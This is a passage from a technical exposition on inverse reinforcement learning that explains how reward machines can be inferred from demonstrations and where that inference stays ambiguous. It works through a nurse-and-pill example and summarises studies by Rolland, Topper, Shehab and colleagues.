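The free numbers in V are not the only ambiguity. An observer who sees only a few histories also has to guess how the person would act after the others. Suppose a nurse visits a patient at eight in the morning, at two and at eight in the evening, and gives a pill at the first visit only. The rule could be "once a day", "only in the morning" or "only at the first visit". The rules agree on this day but not on others:

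| New situation | Once a day | Only in the morning | Only at the first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's first visit is at two, and the patient has had no pill | Give | Wait | Give |
| The patient was asleep at eight, and the robot returns at ten | Give | Give | Wait |
| A relative gave the pill at seven and told the robot | Wait | Give | Give |

Watching a thousand more days on the same schedule would not show which rule the nurse follows, though the nurse's mistakes would help a little. If the nurse sometimes forgets the morning pill and gives one at two instead, the rule is "once a day". If the nurse forgets it and gives none at two, the other two rules both remain possible, and only a day with a late start or an extra morning visit can distinguish them.

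The learner's choice of state can determine which rule it infers, even when no evidence favours that rule over the others. If the state contains the time of day but no record of pills or visits, a Markov reward can express only one of the three rules, "only in the morning". The learner will infer that rule from the nurse's routine, and the problem won't show until the robot is late.

### What narrows the set

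Observing people who have the same reward but act under different conditions can remove most of the freedom in V. Suppose two nurses have the same reward but different discount factors, or work in wards with different dynamics. The formula for r(s, a) must give the same result for both, which yields one equation for every state and action. The unknowns are the two nurses' value functions. Cao and colleagues proved that if the conditions differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check by computer whether the conditions differ enough. With n states, the matrix of the equations must have rank 2n − 1. The rank was the required 35 in each of 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states.

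The two-node pill process passes this test if one nurse has γ = 0.9 and the other has γ = 0.5. The nurse with γ = 0.5 would value the relief after an ordeal of 8 at only 1, and so would usually wait if the ordeal were real. If both nurses readily give the first pill, the learner can rule out the ordeal.

More memory can make the test fail. Suppose the machine also records how many steps have passed since the first pill, and the reward includes an extra 0.45 with the pill, −1.4 one step later and 1 the step after that. The discounted extras add up to 0.45 − 1.26 + 0.81 = 0 at γ = 0.9 and 0.45 − 0.7 + 0.25 = 0 at γ = 0.5, so neither nurse's behaviour reveals them. A third nurse with another discount factor would reveal this pattern, but a pattern one step longer could cancel out for all three. If the reward can depend on an unlimited history, no fixed number of discount factors is enough to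 reveal every such pattern.

Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of people is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather or a clock. For example, a bonus at eight every morning cannot affect behaviour, because nobody can change when eight o'clock comes. This often does no harm. In a grid where wind pushed the agent, observing four agents under different winds did not identify the reward, but every reward consistent with their behaviour also led to optimal policies under new winds.

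A learner that can design the environments needs only a few of them to estimate the reward. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each time. It then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments. But the experimenter must be able to let the agent stay in any state or move it to any other. This is impossible when the states include memory, because a history can only grow longer. For example, a patient who has taken a pill cannot return to a state of never having taken one.

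Limiting how much the reward may vary also reduces the possibilities. Shehab and colleagues look for the explanation with the fewest changes in reward over time. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, which provably gives the minimum. They tested it on a grid of 25 cells with 50 steps and five changes of reward. It found all five changes when given either the exact policy or 8 million recorded runs, but an average of 3.5 from 1 million runs and only 1.1 from 200,000. With too little data, a preference for simple explanations makes a reward look more constant than it is. Likewise, a limit on the number of nodes may exclude the three-step pattern above, but it may also exclude something the person cares about.

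Tying the reward to named propositions can be even more effective. Suppose the learner in the pill problem knows that a step without a pill has reward 0. This rules out the policy-equivalent reward, which gives 1 for waiting in node 1. Any change to V in either node would give waiting a nonzero reward, so observing a single maximum-entropy nurse identifies the reward exactly. Rolland and colleagues found a similar effect in a 400-state model of a company's investments, where the company could not influence some of the state variables. Observing two companies did not determine the reward, but once the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, it could recover the weights exactly.

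This knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. If the medicine is unpleasant and the relief comes later, a learner that allows rewards only when someone gives a pill will infer that the pill is pleasant, with no sign of a mistake until the robot starts work at the clinic. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward. This gives the learner a definite quantity to estimate but no further evidence about the person. A small reward machine limits both the memory and the events that can earn a reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers such machines directly from behaviour by adding the history to the demonstrations.

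## Recovering a reward machine from behaviour, 2018 to 2026

IRL can work on an expanded state only if someone knows what memory to add. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that the necessary memory depends on the reward, which is what the learner is trying to find. Using the whole history as the state would avoid the choice but is impractical. Since 2018, researchers have therefore looked for compact task descriptions that explain a person's behaviour, first temporal-logic formulas and later complete reward machines.

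### Formulas that explain demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia give their learner the environment's transition probabilities, a set of candidate specifications (each a set of acceptable runs) and a prior probability for each candidate. The learner multiplies each prior by the probability that someone trying to satisfy that specification would have produced the demonstrations, then picks the candidate with the highest product.

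The demonstrations don't have to succeed. In one example, an agent on a windy grid tries to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones. The wind pushes it off course and it fails, but its moves still show its goal. A program that searched only for formulas true of the recorded path would not recover that goal.

The pill problem shows why the prior matters. Suppose a nurse acts for two steps, and a run that satisfies the formula is nine times as likely as one that does not. Three candidate formulas then make these predictions:

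| Formula | Runs it allows | Probability of "give, wait" | Probability of "wait, give" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is acceptable | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exactly one pill | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One pill, at the first step | 1 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

After a single demonstration of "give, wait", the narrowest formula has the highest likelihood. In this example, allowing a run that nobody has demonstrated always makes the data less likely, so without a prior the learner would choose a formula that allows only runs it has seen. If "exactly one pill" has twice the prior probability of the narrowest formula, it scores higher after one demonstration of "give, wait" (0.90 against 0.75) but lower after two (0.41 against 0.56). Adding one demonstration with a late pill puts it ahead again.

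Inference depends far more on the prior when tasks are longer. With two actions and eight steps, there are 256 possible runs and 2²⁵⁶ sets of runs, so the designer also has to restrict the candidates. Shah (2018), in *Bayesian inference of temporal task specifications from demonstrations*, used probabilistic programming methods to define priors over formulas and combined them with a domain-independent likelihood function. In a synthetic domain and a real table-setting task, the inferred specifications were over 90% similar to the true ones. However, a specification can closely resemble the true one and still lack an important prohibition.

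Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also made the calculation practical by storing the possible runs in a binary decision diagram, a graph that merges branches with identical continuations. Twenty steps allow about a million runs, but for "exactly one pill" the diagram only has to distinguish no pills, one pill and more than one at each step. They proved that the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the length of the task.

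A learner can also be given information about the reward that ordinary demonstrations lack. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the learner proposes sequences of subgoals, a demonstrator tries each one, and the environment reveals whether it completes the task. The learner builds an automaton from these yes-or-no answers with the L* algorithm, then applies IRL to the product process. On tasks with long sequences and repeated subgoals, its policy was at least nine times as likely to succeed as those of the baselines, which included IRL without memory and IRL with added memory bits.

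### A prior over reward machines

Topper and colleagues infer a reward machine with numerical rewards, rather than a formula, from behaviour alone. They give their learner the environment, the labelling function, the number of nodes and the possible reward values. The learner has to infer the next node and the reward for each combination of node and label.

Each step of a demonstration consists of the agent's state, the sequence of labels so far and the action. To test a candidate machine, the method runs the labels through it to find the current node, then calculates the value of every action in the product process. It then calculates the probability of the whole demonstration, assuming that higher-value actions are exponentially more likely.

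Ordinary Bayesian IRL can average many plausible reward functions, but it is unclear what the average of two reward machines with different transitions would mean. Topper and colleagues therefore use simulated annealing to search for the single most probable machine. The search starts from a random machine and repeatedly proposes random changes. It always accepts a more probable machine and sometimes accepts a less probable one, though less often as the search continues. The search got stuck when it changed only one entry at a time, so the final version changes many entries at once early on and only one or two later.

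The first prior was uniform, but one that favoured simple machines proved more useful. In the experiments, each transition had a prior probability of 3/4 of giving no reward and of 3/5 of staying in the same node.

This prior can favour one of two policy-equivalent rewards, such as the two explanations in the pill problem. In the first, taking the first pill has a reward of 1, and two transitions have zero reward. In the second, taking it has a reward of −8 and brings relief later, and only one transition has zero reward. If the possible rewards are −8, −5, −4, 0 and 1, the prior favours the first explanation by 12 to 1. Further demonstrations never change this ratio, so if the medicine really is unpleasant, the learner will keep favouring the wrong explanation.

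Topper and colleagues tested the method on three grids, running the search three times on each and keeping the most probable machine:

| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a charger, avoiding lava and drying off if wet | 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Take coffee to an office without breaking decorations | 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
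| The same, with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2 | 4 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner could outperform the expert because the expert made random mistakes, while the learner fully optimized the inferred reward. These scores come from the grids where the expert gave the demonstrations, so they do not measure how well the inferred rewards would work elsewhere.

The search covered millions of machines, so Topper and colleagues ruled out an earlier formula-based method that had to compare every pair of candidates. Those comparisons were practical with 930 specifications, but this search would have required trillions of them.

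### Different behaviour means different nodes

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, replaced the random search with a logical argument that comes with a guarantee. They assume that the demonstrator knows the current node and follows a maximum-entropy policy in the product process, while the learner observes only states, labels and actions. In the basic version, the learner is given the exact probability of each action in each state after every possible sequence of labels up to a certain length.

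In any given state, the demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the node. So if two histories end in the same state and the demonstrator then behaves differently, they must have led to different nodes. The method uses this as follows:

1. Compare histories that end in the same state, and list every pair after which the action probabilities differ.
2. Use a logic solver to find the smallest machine that sends the two histories in every listed pair to different nodes.
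3. Combine this machine with the environment and use ordinary IRL to find the rewards, which may depend only on the node and the next label.

This method derives labels from states, so the bedside robot's state again has to record whether it has just given a pill. Suppose a nurse demonstrates the task with the usual rewards, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1. At each step, the nurse gives a pill with probability 0.23 before the first pill and 0.007 afterwards.

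Every history starts with the label "not given". The probability of a pill is 0.23 after this label alone and 0.007 after "not given, given, not given". The state is the same in both cases, so a one-node machine cannot fit. Two machines with two nodes fit every history of up to three labels. One is correct, and in the other a second pill resets the memory. The history "not given, given, given, not given" rules out the incorrect machine, because the nurse is still very unlikely to give a pill after that history.

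Steps 1 and 2 don't require the transition probabilities or the assumption that the demonstrator acts well. They find memory in behaviour whatever its source, so if a nurse alternates between two routes through the ward out of habit, the solver will add a node to track the route, and step 3 will treat the habit as a preference. Step 3 also leaves the usual ambiguity about rewards. The alternative explanation with a reward of −8 remains possible because it depends only on the node and label.

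### Why finite histories are enough

Shehab and colleagues proved that if a learned machine fits all histories up to length |S|u², where |S| is the number of agent states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes, it is policy-equivalent to the true machine. It therefore predicts the same behaviour as the true machine after every history, however long.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learned machine fits every history up to that length but fails on two longer histories that end in the same agent state. The machine puts both histories in the same node, but the demonstrator behaves differently after one than after the other.

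When the true machine and the learned machine run side by side, each step can be recorded as a combination of the agent's state, the true machine's node and the learned machine's node. There are at most |S| × u × u combinations, so any longer history must contain the same one twice. The steps between the two occurrences form a loop. Cutting it out leaves a possible history, because the agent's state is the same at both ends, and this shorter history ends in the same combination as the original.

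Repeating this shortens both histories to at most |S|u² steps. Each shortened history still ends at its original true node, so the demonstrator still behaves differently after the two. Each also ends at its original learned node, so the learned machine still puts both in one node. But histories this short were already in the data, and the solver had to send these two to different nodes, which contradicts the assumption that the machine fitted the data.

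In practice, histories much shorter than the bound can be enough. The pill process has two agent states and two nodes, which gives a bound of 8, but histories of length four determine the machine. Shehab and colleagues also tested a patrol task in which a robot visits four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells. With four nodes, the bound is 256, but histories of length six left only six solutions, all of them the true machine with its nodes renamed. When they added a hallway between the rooms, the robot needed more steps to reach the later nodes, and they used histories of length nine.

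An optional assumption is that if a label has just moved the machine to a new node, repeating that label immediately cannot move it again. This saves a lot of work; in the patrol task, it reduced the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264. In the pill task, it would rule out the machine that resets after a second pill. But it would also rule out the correct machine for a patient who needs exactly two pills in a row, because that machine has to count repeated labels.

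### When success and violation look the same

A policy-equivalent machine can omit distinctions that matter to the person. Shehab and colleagues found an example in which a robot stacking three coloured blocks has to build one configuration and then another, while avoiding a forbidden one. It earns a reward of 1 at every step after it succeeds. If it builds the forbidden configuration, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards.

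The true machine has four nodes, including one for success and one for violation. In both of these, the robot's actions don't affect its future reward, so a maximum-entropy policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and behaviour looks the same after success as after violation. With histories of length eight, the solver found a three-node machine that merges the two outcomes. With four nodes allowed, more than 1,000 machines fitted.

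Shehab and colleagues take the large number of solutions as a sign that recovering a machine of the true size requires longer histories. Longer histories could rule out some of the alternatives, but not all. For example, a machine could move from the success node to the violation node at the next label and still predict the same random behaviour forever.

The three-node machine can still create the right incentives in this environment. It can give the whole value of success, which is 100 with the paper's discount factor of 0.99, as a single reward and nothing afterwards. But it doesn't record whether the robot succeeded or broke the rule, which would matter if the robot later had a chance to repair the damage.

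The same loss can occur in the pill problem. Suppose a second pill causes lasting harm, with a reward of −0.5 at that step and every later one. With γ = 0.9, this is equivalent to a single penalty of −5. If each further pill adds another penalty of −5, the nurse behaves exactly as before. Describing the person's wishes now takes three nodes, for no pills, one pill and too many. But the nurse is just as reluctant to give another pill after one as after two, so the smallest machine that fits the nurse's behaviour has only two nodes.

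Suppose the robot moves to a ward with an antidote that stops the harm from the next step on, and giving it has a reward of −1. The robot should give the antidote after an overdose, when it prevents harm worth 4.5, but not after a single pill. A robot with the two-node machine cannot tell these patients apart. Its designer could not fix this by correcting the rewards, because the machine has no node to which the harm could be assigned.

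### Learning from recorded demonstrations

Nobody has exact action probabilities for a real person. The published version of the paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the method to recorded demonstrations. It estimates the probabilities by counting how often each action follows each history in each state. These estimates can differ by chance, which could make one node look like two, so the method lists a pair of histories only if a statistical test shows with high confidence that the behaviour after them differs.

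The error in an estimate is the sum of the absolute errors in its action probabilities. For k actions and n observations after a given history, the probability that this error exceeds ε is at most (2ᵏ − 2)exp(−nε²/2). The method sets ε to half the distance between the two estimates and lists the pair if their two bounds add up to no more than a chosen limit.

With a limit of 0.05, the learner needs about 155 observations of what the nurse does after "not given, given, given, not given" to rule out the pill machine that resets after a second dose. The nurse produces this history in only about 0.15% of runs, because it requires a mistake, so the learner would need about 100,000 runs. Learning what the person would want after a mistake takes more runs when the demonstrator makes fewer mistakes.

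Some pairs will still be wrong, and a single wrong pair can leave the solver with no solution. Shehab and colleagues therefore have the solver search for the machine that satisfies as many pairs as possible. Every label must still lead from each node to exactly one node.

They tested how many demonstrations the block-stacking tasks need. The first task has three configurations to build in order, and the second has the forbidden configuration. Each demonstration lasted 20 steps:

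| Demonstrations | Solutions for the ordered task | Solutions with a forbidden configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

Each machine counts twice because two of its nodes can swap names. A million demonstrations therefore identified the machine for the ordered task but left two possible machines for the other task. In one of these, the forbidden configuration has no effect once the robot has built the first stack, so a robot using it would ignore the prohibition from halfway through the task. The right history could have ruled out this machine, but the demonstrator seldom produces that history because it acts at random after a violation.

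In another test, a simulated robot arm had to touch blue, yellow and red targets in that order. Shehab and colleagues divided its positions and speeds into about 17.4 million states and recorded a million runs. Between 1.4% and 1.9% of the listed pairs were wrong, and no machine satisfied the whole list. The more tolerant solver narrowed the possibilities to two machines, not counting renamed copies. Removing the wrong pairs by hand left the same two, so the remaining ambiguity came from the data, not the errors.

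They also used 200 recorded trajectories of thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. The solver found a two-node machine that changes node when the mouse reaches water, which agrees with earlier observations that the mice look for water first and then explore or go home. The policy predicted from the inferred rewards was only slightly closer to the observed policy than a random policy was, with a distance of 2.66 compared with 2.97. The evidence that the mice's behaviour changes after drinking is therefore stronger than the evidence about what they value.

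### Learning the labels too

All these methods require someone to choose the labels. In a 2026 extension, Shehab and colleagues infer the labelling function together with the machine. The learner compares histories of raw states, and the solver must find both which states share a label and which transitions the labels cause in the machine. The bound on history length, |S|u², still applies.

In a simulated warehouse, a robot repeatedly collected an item and delivered it while avoiding a danger zone. With histories of length nine, the method gave the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone separate labels, and gave everywhere else a single label. All 12 solutions matched the true machine and labels except for the names. With histories of length three, more than 150,000 candidates remained.

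Longer histories narrow the candidates but produce a huge number of constraints. In the patrol task, histories of length nine gave 414 million pairs, taking up about 25 gigabytes. The solver used a random sample of these pairs and recovered the true machine and labels, apart from renaming.

Most of those pairs add nothing, so Shehab and colleagues also developed a method that queries the demonstrator about selected histories. It looks for two histories that end in the same state and lead to the same node in about half of the remaining candidates, then queries how the demonstrator would act after each. If the answers differ, the method can rule out every candidate that merges the two histories. If the answers are the same, it rules out nothing, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

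In the warehouse, this method chose up to 250 pairs at each history length, based on a sample of 100 candidates. It found the correct solutions in all 15 trials by length 12, while random questions had not done so by length 20. In the patrol task, the savings were as follows:

| Method | History length | Pairs | Memory for pairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All histories | 9 | 414 million | 24.76 GB | 7,186 seconds |
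| Selected questions | 13 | 292,000 | 0.147 GB | 3,545 seconds |

Solving the initial problem with histories of length six took most of the remaining time. The paper queried a computed policy, which could give exact action probabilities after any history. A nurse could say what to do after an accidental double dose without one having to happen, but probably couldn't say how often they would choose each action.

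### Memory that the learner cannot see

Shehab and colleagues' guarantees apply to small, discrete environments in which the learner knows the policy almost completely. They also require the demonstrator's memory to depend only on states that the learner observes. The 2026 method doesn't need to be given a labelling function, but it still builds its labels from recorded states.

If the demonstrator knows something that the record omits, the method can misattribute the effects of that knowledge to memory. Suppose that on half the days, a colleague has already given the pill before the demonstration starts. The nurse knows this, but it is missing from the learner's record. On those days, the nurse gives a pill with probability 0.007 at each step. On the other days, the probability is 0.23 at each step until the nurse gives the first pill.

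Across all days, the nurse gives a pill at the first step about 12% of the time. After each wait, it is more likely that the colleague has already given the pill, so the nurse is less likely to give one at the next step. After five waits, the probability is about 6%. Because behaviour in the same state differs after one, two and three waits, the learner infers that each number of waits leads to a different node.

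With exact probabilities, the solver would need another node for every additional wait, so no finite machine could fit histories of every length. With limited data, the solver might find a small machine that appears to count the nurse's waits. The number of waits affects the learner's predictions only because it is evidence about the colleague's visit, and the nurse doesn't care about the number itself.
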